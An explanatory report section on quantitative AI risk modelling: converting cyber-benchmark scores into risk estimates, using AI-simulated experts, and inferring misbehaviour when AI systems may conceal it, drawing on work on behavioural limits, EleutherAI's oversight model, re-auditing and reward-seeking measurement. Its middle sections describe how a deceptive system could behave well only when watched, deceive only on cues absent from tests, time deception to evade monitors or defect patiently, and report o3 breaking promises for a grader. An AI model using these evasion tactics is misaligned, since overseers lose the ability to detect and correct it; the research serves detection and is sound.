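### From a score to a capability level

A benchmark score must be converted to one of the levels that the experts considered, which loses information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 (55%) of the 37 Cybench tasks on which Anthropic tested it. The team counted five untested tasks as failures, which gave a score of 48% on the full set, and assumed that the system could solve the easiest 48% of tasks. The fastest human team had taken 45 minutes to solve the hardest of these.

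Nobody had estimated the factors for that task, so the team used the nearest easier task that had estimates. For the AI-simulated experts described below, this was a 43-minute task. The human experts had considered fewer tasks, and the nearest was an 11-minute one. The same score therefore represents a much weaker AI in the human version of the model.

The conversion for BountyBench is stranger because it adds up difficulty ranks. The best system had solved five tasks, which the team ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. An error in the conversion matters more than an error in a single factor because it affects every factor tied to that benchmark.

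### What a Cybench task implies about malware

An earlier workshop tested the mapping on one stage of an attack on a large company. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with an AI's help. The experts received a baseline of 25% for success without AI, taken from professional forecasters in another study. They then considered five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours.

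The experts' estimates implied a success rate of 30–35% with the AI systems of early 2025, and 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts completed the workshop, and the researchers excluded two for misreading the question. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

Most of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For a task that took the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining experts in one group gave estimates averaging 58%, while the two in the other group both gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI this capable would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know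 how to use an AI well.

With all other factors unchanged, moving from 33% to 58% would raise expected harm by about three-quarters. More accurate Cybench scores would not resolve this difference, since both groups were told exactly what the AI could do. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommend experiments comparing people's success at realistic tasks with and without AI.

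### AI-simulated experts

Human estimates are slow and difficult to collect. SaferAI approached 43 experts to recruit nine for the ransomware model, and the process can take weeks or months. For the other eight models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of human experts, giving it five invented professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst.

The ransomware model has estimates from both human and simulated experts, which allows a comparison. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human experts on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of groups, their estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such gaps compound when factors are multiplied, so if two factors were each 70% lower, the total would be about eleven times smaller. In the full model, the human experts' estimates of how much AI raises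 total risk were far higher than the simulated experts', in places by more than a factor of ten.

The method had passed several earlier tests. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks, responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders, and gave estimates similar to those of one of the two workshop groups. When the team described the same AI systems first by their Cybench results and then by their BountyBench results, the two sets of estimates differed by less than 3.6 percentage points.

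But the simulated experts sometimes estimated that attackers would benefit less from an AI that could do a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also do all the easier ones. In two of the nine models, large-company ransomware and state espionage, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts' predictions that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the shape of their answers.

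The shape matters because the model uses averages. For quantities, the team fitted a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its limits and m is the most likely value. If the number of groups has limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will attract more groups and answers 11, with limits of 8 and 14. The average number of groups in the model then falls to 11, even though the best guess rose from 10 to 11.

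A deeper objection is that the checks are circular. They mostly compare simulated experts with human experts, whose estimates no outcome has yet confirmed. When the workshop groups disagreed, matching one of them was not evidence of accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the system whose Cybench score defined the best available AI, so it was in effect estimating its own usefulness to criminals. The profiles suggested some answers too. One described a defence specialist who makes conservative estimates of attackers' abilities, so it is hard to tell whether a low estimate came from knowledge or from the instructions.

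SaferAI's researchers accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They had a cybersecurity expert review all the simulated estimates for implausible values. In a separate test of expert review, they replaced three of the twelve baseline probabilities with false values before sending the set to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and only baseline values, which are easier to check than the effects of an AI that does not yet exist. An analyst who uses simulated experts in an inversion should also not count five profiles of one AI system as five independent forecasters.

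### Re-weighting the model with a forecast

The ransomware model could also be used to infer its inputs from its outputs. The illustration below is not SaferAI's, and it uses only eight draws, where a real analysis would use many thousands. In it, there are either 10 or 40 groups, each group makes either 200 or 500 attempts a year, and the success rate is either 6%, close to the baseline, or 12%, if AI has doubled it. All eight combinations start with the same probability.

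Forecasters give a 50% chance of fewer than 250 successful attacks next year, a 40% chance of 250 to 1,000, and a 10% chance of more than 1,000. The starting distribution implies 25%, 50% and 25%, so the analyst multiplies the weights in the three ranges by 2, 0.8 and 0.4.

| Groups | Attempts per group | Success rate | Successful attacks | Starting weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
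| 10 | 200 | 6% | 120 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10 | 200 | 12% | 240 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10 | 500 | 6% | 300 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 200 | 6% | 480 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 500 | 12% | 600 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 200 | 12% | 960 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 500 | 6% | 1,200 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 40 | 500 | 12% | 2,400 | 12.5% | 5% |

The average number of successful attacks falls from about 790 to 504. The chance that there are 40 groups falls from 50% to 30%, and so does the chance of 500 attempts per group. But the chance that AI has doubled the success rate stays at exactly 50%, so in this example the forecast provides no information about the parameter that an AI policymaker would most want to know.

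The number of groups varies by a factor of four and the success rate by only a factor of two, so the number of groups does more to determine which range a draw falls into. Re-weighting tends to change the parameters with the widest starting ranges most, so the experts' ranges matter a good deal, and their quality was uneven. Experts might be expected to give wider ranges when they are further from the group's average. In SaferAI's study, the correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

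To compare a forecast of financial losses with SaferAI's model, an analyst would also need to simulate the random number of attacks in a year. SaferAI's simulation produces a distribution over *expected* annual harm, which leaves out random variation from year to year. Suppose a kind of attack on the power grid happens once every ten years on average and costs $1 billion. Expected harm is $100 million a year, but actual losses next year will probably be zero. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of no loss agrees with the model, but the two distributions would seem to contradict each other if the analyst compared them directly.

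### How errors end up in the parameters

A flawed model gives a wrong estimate of harm when engineers run it forwards. If an analyst inverts the model instead, its output matches the forecast by construction, and the error ends up in the inferred parameters. For example, if the model leaves out something that forecasters took into account, re-weighting shifts the parameters to compensate.

SaferAI's models describe in detail how attackers might use AI but assume that companies' defences stay the same, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Forecasters may disagree. Suppose those in the illustration expected few successful attacks because companies would use AI to fix software flaws. The analyst would still conclude that there were probably only ten groups, even though the forecasters didn't believe this.

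The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. If developers' safeguards stop half of the attackers, a forecast that accounts for those safeguards will again make some other factor look smaller than it is.

Missing scenarios cause errors in the opposite direction. The ransomware model covers only break-ins through software flaws, which Murray and colleagues estimate make up about 29% of cases. A forecast of otherwise similar ransomware attacks by every route would be more than three times as high. If an analyst fitted the model to that forecast without adjustment, the model would need three times as many attempts, or a much higher success rate, to match it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a model would normally include a "leak" term for unlisted causes, but they set it to zero for simplicity. Their choice of scenarios also favours attacks that were common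 in the past, so it would leave out a new kind of attack made possible by AI.

Assumptions about independence are harder to notice. Both benchmark scores tend to rise as AI improves, so attackers may make more attempts and succeed more often in the same year. Using the same capability level for several factors captures part of this correlation. But the model doesn't link the probability of success to the number of groups, although easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers.

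To see the effect, suppose AI may double the number of attempts, with probability a, and may double the success rate, with probability b. Forecasters give a 50% chance that successful attacks stay the same, a 30% chance that they double and a 20% chance that they quadruple. If the two effects are independent, then

ab = 20% and (1 − a)(1 − b) = 50%

Together these equations require a + b = 70%. But two numbers that add up to 70% have a product of at most 12.25%, so no values of a and b fit. The closest independent model, measured by relative information, puts the chance of quadrupling at about 12%. This cuts the probability of the worst outcome by about two-fifths, even though the forecast is consistent if both effects depend on how capable AI becomes. An analyst can avoid this error by re-weighting individual draws, because the new weights can link the two effects, but not by adjusting each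 factor's distribution separately.

The baseline also contains a different kind of link, between the number of attempts and the success rate. The team derived one of its three estimates of attempts per group by dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10%, which gave 350 attempts a year. The probabilities of the model's stages multiply to 6.4%, which would give about 550. So if the true success rate is lower than the team believes, the number of attempts must be higher to explain the same history. Drawing the two values independently produces combinations that the historical record makes unlikely.

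Large errors can come from a single shared cause. All nine SaferAI models depend on benchmark results, so if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, every model will underestimate the risk. Comparing the models with one another would not reveal the error.

### Ways to expose the errors

One remedy is to admit in the model that its output may be wrong. Statisticians do this with a *discrepancy term*, an extra uncertain quantity that stands for the difference between the model and the world. In the illustration, let

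successful attacks = D × groups × attempts × success rate

where D is 1 if defences stay the same and ½ if better defences halve the number of successes. The analyst considers both equally likely, which gives 16 combinations, and re-weights them to fit the same forecast. The chance of 40 groups is now 41%, compared with 30% before. The chance that defences have improved rises slightly, to 54%.

The extra term stops the number of groups from absorbing the whole correction. But as with q and d in the deception model, the forecast concerns only the product, so the starting distribution determines how much of a low forecast is attributed to better defences and how much to fewer attackers. If D could take any value, it could explain any forecast, and the analyst would learn almost nothing about the other factors.

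Another approach is to fit several models and report them side by side. The chance of 40 groups is 30% in the model with static defences and 49% in a second model, where defences certainly improve and D is always ½. Both reproduce the forecast exactly, so the gap between them measures how much the answer depends on an assumption about defence. The second model also needed much less re-weighting, because its implied forecast was already 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. This favours it only weakly here, since the equal starting weights were arbitrary.

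Neither method tests the result against anything new, but the analyst can do so by holding back some forecasts from the fitting and checking whether the fitted model predicts them. Suppose the forecasters also gave a 45% chance that 40 groups would be active. The model with static defences implies 30%, which is a clear warning. The second model implies 49% and the mixed model 41%, which are close to the forecast. A held-back forecast should concern a different part of the model from the forecasts used in the fitting, because the fitted model would probably match another forecast of total attacks whatever the reason for its error.

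SaferAI's baseline can be checked this way without new forecasts. When estimating attempts, the team assumed that a group needs about 12 paid ransoms a year to sustain itself and keep its members motivated. At the model's most likely values, a group makes 200 attempts and gets paid in 1.9% of them, or about four times. The team gave the 12-ransom figure less weight than its estimate of how many attacks a group could manage. Still, the threefold gap suggests that the number of attempts, the success rates or the assumed need for ransoms should change.

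Agreement with held-back forecasts shows only that the model fits what forecasters believe. If forecasters share a mistake, the model can match their forecasts and still be wrong, so checking it against real outcomes matters more. SaferAI plans to register predictions before the results are known for studies that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. It also hopes to use data from security firms. One of its ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can do every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues expect that security firms would notice a rise that large. They warn that any change will be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI capability, because AI systems and the attack figures are both changing quickly.

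### Whether to ask for the total instead

Estimating the parts introduces many errors, so asking experts for the total may seem better, and Murray and colleagues concede much of the case for doing so. An expert who estimates whether attackers will get into a network can draw on general experience, including routes that no model lists. Splitting the question into steps leaves some of those routes out. Two experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen.

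They split it anyway for mostly practical reasons. A narrow step is easier to think about and to connect with a benchmark, and it shows where experts disagree. If the two groups at the workshop had estimated only total losses, nobody would have learned that they differed over what can be learned from hacking puzzles. Defenders also need to know which stage of an attack to make harder.

A single total is also hard to estimate when harm is uneven. Damage per attack probably has a long tail, in which a few disasters account for much of the expected loss, and experts find it hard to include those disasters in an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such tails separately. A question about the chance that losses exceed a stated amount would be easier to settle and more useful for setting a limit on acceptable risk.

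An analyst can use both. One group of experts can estimate the factors while a different group forecasts total attacks or losses without seeing the model. If the model's total and the forecast differ by a factor of ten, the analyst should look for a missing scenario or a misread question before re-weighting anything. After ruling those out, the analyst can run an inversion with the forecast total as the observable and the first group's estimates of the factors as the starting distribution.

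## Inference when an AI system may conceal its behaviour

In the deception model, the rate q is the same whether or not anyone is watching. If a system behaved better under observation, that assumption would fail, and the test results and incident reports behind most forecasts would not describe how it acts unobserved. Anthropic gives the example of a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in controlled lab settings. Its developer has to decide what further evidence, if any, would justify deploying it widely.

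### Why good behaviour may be uninformative

The pessimistic argument is that a deceptive system has a reason to behave well whenever its overseers might be watching, if it expects them to retrain or restrict it for misbehaving. Analysts should then expect both honest and deceptive systems to behave well in tests. If so, forecasts of behaviour in tests cannot help them work out which kind of system the developer has built.

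The inversion formula gives the same result. Suppose an analyst thinks a system has an 80% chance of being honest, and a 95% chance of passing a planned safety test whether it is honest or deceptive (invented figures). Forecasters put the chance of a pass at 99%. Inversion multiplies the probability of every world with a pass by 99/95 and of every world with a failure by 1/5. These factors are the same for honest and deceptive systems, so the chance that the system is honest stays at 80%. Running the test would also leave it at 80%, whatever the result.

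Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The theorem assumes that tests cover a finite set of situations, that systems can respond to cues associated with testing, and that at least two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can tell those two systems apart, even with more results from the same tests. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that such a pair exists. The theorem doesn't establish how likely developers are to build the deceptive system, so that probability still has to come from the starting distribution.

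There is some reason not to make that probability negligible. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that very different motives can all lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning (training that strengthens highly scored behaviour) would favour. A system might want reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

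A system can also pass every test and fail in use without any intent to deceive. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails around the safe bridge, but half of the real layouts don't. One agent needs the guardrails to find its way. Another treats them as a sign that it is in a test, and takes a dangerous shortcut when they are missing. Both agents pass the tests, but a developer would want to respond to them very differently.

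### Why concealment may fail

To behave well only when watched, a system has to know when that is. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and ordinary use. Let I be the information that a system's surroundings give it about which of the two it is in, measured with natural logarithms and treating both as equally likely. The probability of any given kind of action can then differ between them by at most

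√(2I)

Suppose a system is right 60% of the time when it guesses whether it is being tested. Then I is about 0.02, and the limit is about 20 percentage points. If the system deceives whenever it guesses that it isn't being tested, it will deceive on 60% of real tasks and 40% of test tasks, so evaluators will soon notice.

A more cautious system could avoid this by deceiving less often. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that no test contains. A system that deceives only on those tasks will never fail a test, but it has to behave honestly on the other 99%. It would give up little if that 1% included the tasks where deception could do the most damage. In that case, a low q would provide little reassurance, and the risk model would need a separate parameter for the harm from each deceptive act.

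Careful timing would also undermine the test with planted deceptive acts. Suppose overseers catch 80% of the planted acts but only 10% of the real ones, because the system waits until they are likely to miss its deception. If they detect real deception on 0.1% of tasks, an estimate using the 80% catch rate would put q at about 0.13%, when the true value is 1%.

The evidence suggests that some systems respond to being tested and don't completely hide it. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research often mentioned the evaluation in their chain of thought, and they misbehaved more when researchers removed their awareness of being evaluated. The paper's title suggests that test results can also overstate a system's propensity to misbehave, if the system misbehaves to please researchers who seem to expect it.

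A model's internal activations sometimes contain signs that it is aware of being graded, even when its words don't. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations that detected awareness of a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These included cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using internal evidence to tell systems apart. But awareness of a grader is not deception, and researchers haven't yet established which internal features reliably indicate honesty or deceit.

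### EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

Concealment may also come late, because systems need time to develop ways of avoiding detection. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a mathematical model of this race in 2026. The model concerns the labour of building AI, a growing share of which AI systems do themselves. *Cooperative* AI labour helps keep later systems under human oversight, while *uncooperative* AI labour makes them harder to oversee and tends to make them uncooperative too.

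In slightly simplified notation, u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, c = 1 − u is the cooperative share, and h is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. New uncooperative labour appears at the rate

F_u = (1 − R)(k_c·c + k_h·h + k_u·u)

The terms k_c·c and k_h·h represent *leakage*, the uncooperative behaviour that cooperative AI systems and people produce by accident. The term k_u·u represents *self-propagation*, in which uncooperative labour produces more of itself. R is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, so 1 − R is the share that remains.

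Total new labour is

F = c + h + k_u·u − δR(k_c·c + k_h·h + k_u·u)

where δ is the fraction of the intercepted labour that goes to waste, as when a filter discards an output. The rest becomes cooperative labour, as when developers retrain a faulty model. The uncooperative share then changes at the rate

u′ = γ(F_u/F − u)

The variable u moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour at a speed γ, which depends on how quickly new systems replace old ones. A prime (′) means change per unit increase in the logarithm of total AI labour, not per year, so fast and slow AI progress follow the same path at different speeds. Human labour stays constant while AI labour grows, so h′ = −h.

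Detection depends on three stocks, each measured relative to total AI labour. Problems that developers have documented but not fixed are b, problems that they have fixed are s, and the accumulated obstacles to detection are e. The observed and repaired fractions of misbehaviour are

O = (b + s)/(b + s + e) and R = s/(b + s + e)

and the stocks change at the rates

b′ = μ(c + h/η)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

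e′ = κ + aμu/F − e

People and cooperative AI systems produce monitoring with productivity μ, and developers repair documented problems at rate ρ. Obstacles to detection arise because automation makes AI development harder to follow, even if no system tries to hide anything (κ), and because uncooperative labour works on evasion (aμu). The last term in each equation reflects dilution as AI labour grows.

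| Parameter | Meaning | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| k_c, k_h | Leakage from cooperative AI and from people | 0.062 each | Calculated from today's estimated u, assuming the two are equal |
| k_u | Self-propagation of uncooperative labour, relative to cooperative | 1 | Assumed equal |
| ρ | Speed of repair | 1.27 | Decline of known misbehaviour across Anthropic's models |
| δ | Intercepted labour that goes to waste | 0.7 | Rough judgment |
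| γ | Speed at which new systems replace old ones | 1.75 | Pace of major model releases |
| a | Output of evasion per unit of uncooperative labour, relative to monitoring per unit of cooperative labour | 2 | Judgment |
| η | AI's skill at monitoring, relative to people's | 1 | Assumed equal |
| μ, κ | Productivity of monitoring, and growth of obstacles without deliberate evasion | About 1 each | Set to match assumed present and long-run values of O |

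EleutherAI's central estimates for the present are that u is 5%, O is 50% and people contribute five times as much labour as AI. With these values, about 28% of misbehaviour is found and repaired, and the uncooperative share of new labour is about 5.1%, so u barely moves. If human labour became negligible and nothing else changed, that share would rise to 8.0%, because people would no longer dilute the labour that reproduces itself. EleutherAI therefore expects the rate of misbehaviour to rise faster as AI takes over more of its own development, unless developers put more effort into detecting and repairing it.

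In the central case, u eventually settles at about 25%, well above EleutherAI's 10% threshold for high risk. The equations imply that developers would then observe only about a third of misbehaviour, so the observed rate would be about 8%.

### One observed rate, many true rates

The model's most important inputs are hidden parameters. Among its changing quantities, only the observed rate of misbehaviour is based directly on data, and that rate is the product O × u. The deception model has the same problem, since its detected rate r is the product q × d.

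EleutherAI takes 2.5% as today's observed rate. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors measured deception rates in ordinary use ranging from 1.6% for a version of GPT-5.2 to 4.8% for o3. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but only in fractions of a percent in more natural scenarios. Neither source measures quite the right rate, because most ordinary use doesn't involve building AI and the audits deliberately gave systems incentives to misbehave.

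Evidence about O is even weaker. In experiments, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of agents' hidden side tasks, depending on what the monitors could see. EleutherAI uses that range, with a central value of 50%. At 50%, an observed rate of 2.5% implies a true rate of 5%. Across the full range, the implied true rate runs from 2.8% to 8.3%.

The same 2.5% is also compatible with a far worse scenario. In EleutherAI's example, leakage is about 0.47, the uncooperative share is already near 40%, and developers observe only about 7% of misbehaviour. EleutherAI considers such a low value of O implausible, but the observed rate alone provides no evidence against it.

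Today's misbehaviour may also not belong in the model, because a system that cheats on a coding task may do nothing to make its successors cheat. EleutherAI treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating because it expects this to become more common, but calls the assumption crude. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5% instead of 25%. Measuring the 2.5% figure more precisely would not show which result is closer to the truth, because the difference depends on how misbehaviour affects later systems.

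### What the observed rate can reveal

To see how much observation helps, EleutherAI drew random values for seven uncertain parameters and ran the model forward with each set. A world "ends well" if its uncooperative share stays below 10% in the long run. The table compares observed misbehaviour with today's level at two points. The first is *parity*, when AI contributes as much as people to AI development, which EleutherAI estimates is about a year away.

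| What developers observe | Sampled worlds that end well |
|---|---|
| Before any observation | 35% |
| At parity, a rate at or below today's | 60% |
| At parity, a rate above today's | 29% |
| When AI labour is five times human labour, a rate at or below today's | 79% |
| When AI labour is five times human labour, a rate above today's | 22% |

These percentages imply that the reassuring result at parity occurs in only about a fifth of the sampled worlds, and is about 2.8 times as common in worlds that end well as in the rest. So the claim that observation can't distinguish good worlds from bad ones is too strong for this model. New uncooperative labour makes detection harder only gradually, and it has to operate for a while before it can develop new ways to hide. Observed misbehaviour therefore usually rises when true misbehaviour does, though by less.

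An analyst can apply Jeffrey's rule to a forecast of the reading at parity. If forecasters give a 40% chance that the reading will be at or below today's level, the probability of a good outcome becomes 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 29%, or about 41%. This is only slightly higher than 35%. Even if forecasters were certain of a reassuring reading, the probability would rise only to 60%.

A good record never proves that a world is safe, because for every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Some of these pairs may be separable in practice, however, since two points is nearly as large as today's whole observed rate. An audit of several thousand tasks could easily distinguish 2.5% from 4.5% if its methods stayed the same. Alarms are more conclusive because, by parity, a third of the sampled paths are more than one point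 away from every good path.

Sudden changes are easier to notice than gradual ones. EleutherAI modelled the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a new generation of AI is abruptly far less cooperative than the last, as a jump in leakage to 0.9. The observed rate of uncooperative behaviour rises clearly and then falls, because the new uncooperative labour arrives before it has had time to work on evading detection. The world in which 40% of labour is uncooperative and 7% is observed to be so reaches the same near-total takeover without any obvious warning.

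The 35% deserves little confidence. EleutherAI drew self-propagation uniformly from 0.85 to 1.35, so in 70% of draws uncooperative labour reproduces itself better than cooperative labour, although the central estimate is parity. This matters because raising self-propagation by 3–4% in the central case leads to full takeover, according to *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, an essay by the model's main author, David Johnston. Johnston doesn't put much weight on the outputs as predictions, because the data provide so little information about leakage and self-propagation.

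EleutherAI lists further limitations of the model. In it, the rates of leakage, self-propagation and repair stay constant, developers never "correct" cooperative labour by mistake, and policy doesn't respond to bad news. The equations also become unreliable when uncooperative labour is common, since it might then attack cooperative labour directly instead of just avoiding detection. Letting leakage and self-propagation vary over time lowers the share of worlds that end well from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the variation.

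These results do not cover the main concern of the pessimistic argument, a system that does almost nothing wrong while it waits for a rare opportunity. Johnston calls this patient defection and offers two reasons to think overseers could still cope. If such systems spread deliberately, cooperative researchers with far more resources would probably discover the method first. If they become common for other reasons, later audits should take longer and longer to finish finding misbehaviour in old systems, which would be a warning. Johnston presents these reasons as plausible but not conclusive. Both assume that nearly all AI labour is cooperative to begin with, and Johnston accepts that developers would need other grounds to believe this.

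### Re-auditing old systems

An audit of today's systems with today's methods gives only O × u. EleutherAI proposes saving those systems, along with the context of their work, and auditing them again as methods improve. For a system from time t and methods from a later time t′, the observed fraction is

O(t, t′) = m(t′) / (m(t′) + e(t))

where m = b + s is the stock of monitoring. The obstacles e(t) belong to the old system and no longer grow, while m(t′) does. The observed fraction should therefore approach 1, and the share of misbehaviour that auditors find should level off at the true rate.

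Applied to the two worlds that look the same today, the formula gives very different results.

| Monitoring stock | True rate 5%, half observed today | True rate 36%, 7% observed today |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 times today's | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| 10 times today's | 4.5% | 15% |
| No limit | 5% | 36% |

Forecasts of later audits would therefore suit an inversion much better than forecasts of current ones. For example, forecasters could estimate what share of a saved sample of AI coding sessions from 2026 a named auditor will flag in 2029. Those who expect 4% and those who expect 15% disagree about something that today's observed rate doesn't settle, and the audit will show who was closer.

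There is some evidence that newer audits find more misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's recent model cards (the reports it publishes with new models) include scores for such behaviour from Petri, an automated auditing tool. EleutherAI compared the same models' scores across successive cards and found that they tended to rise as the tool changed. This evidence is limited because the scores are on a scale from 1 to 10 and don't measure how often the behaviour occurs, and because the AI systems that judge the behaviour also changed.

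A harsher judge would raise an unchanged model's scores even if it found no more real misbehaviour. A reader of Johnston's essay raised this problem and noted that a rising count means little unless auditors track false positives. If 95% of behaviour is cooperative and a new audit wrongly flags 3% of it, those false positives alone add about 2.9 percentage points to the measured rate, which is more than the entire rate observed today.

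A levelling off in the measured rate of misbehaviour can also mislead, because it may only mean that audit methods have stopped improving. EleutherAI therefore checks both that the newest audits still find misbehaviour in new systems that older audits missed, and that they find little more in old systems. Even then, deception that no method can recognise would not be counted. If it made up a quarter of all misbehaviour, a true rate of 5% would appear to level off at 3.75%.

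Saved transcripts from real use are better evidence than a rerun of an old system, as long as the misbehaviour left some trace in them. The system may recognise the audit and behave well when it is rerun, but it can't change the records of what it has already done. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends preserving model weights, audit software and the context of development work. Recreating that context can be difficult, because AI agents often search the web and the pages change.

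Any answer comes late and applies to an old system, so a company deciding whether to release a new one would have to assume that the new system's hidden rates resemble those of its predecessors. EleutherAI suggests shortening this gap by using older, better-understood systems to build AI.

### Measuring motive by changing beliefs

Another approach is to create a situation in which different motives lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues study *reward-seeking*, the tendency to do what the system believes a grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking system and one that follows the developers' intentions behave identically. Their behaviour should diverge if both believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

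The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a behaviour and the developers prefer its opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how an AI responded. If R₁ is the rate of the behaviour in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second, the measure of reward-seeking is

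Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference over its users'. Both preferences have to appear because a model that learns only the grader's may infer that its users share it.

The method worked fairly well on models with known motives. The team trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the correct motive in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training rather than to a flaw in the measure.

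They then examined o3 at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so Δ rose from about 0.75 to 4.2. On average, the model's preference for the grader also grew in tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Its preferences in conflicts between other parties changed much less.

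In a risk model, Δ could be a more informative observable than good behaviour. Suppose an analyst thinks a system is equally likely to be reward-seeking or faithful, and expects a large Δ in 80% of reward-seeking systems and 10% of faithful ones. If forecasters give a 60% chance that the next model will have a large Δ, inversion raises the probability that it is reward-seeking from 50% to about 61%. These figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from tests on models with known motives.

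The approach assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs, that the model acts on them, and that it doesn't recognise the documents as planted. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether these assumptions will hold for more capable models. They needed many attempts to get reliable results, so a small Δ in a new model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed. The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run on mostly short programming tasks.

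Even an accurate Δ doesn't fully identify a system's motive. A system may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification until it can pursue something else, and in either case it would side with the grader under oversight. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives, so a low Δ wouldn't rule out the others. A large Δ is still a warning that the system's honesty in tests may depend on what it thinks the tests reward.

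### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Tests miss some misbehaviour simply because it is rare. If a system misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a million real tasks will almost certainly include at least one case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from tests in which the behaviour may never occur.

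They measure each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Most values are tiny, but the largest follow a pattern. Let p_n be the level that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

ln(1/n) = αψ + β, where ψ = −ln(−ln p_n)

Fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test gives the constants α and β, and extending the line predicts p_n for larger n. Suppose p_n is 0.1% for one query in 100 and 1% for one in 1,000. Then −ln p_n falls by a third each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is about 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

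Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one, but on those questions the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

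The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the fitted line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Because the line is fitted to just ten points, the result is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

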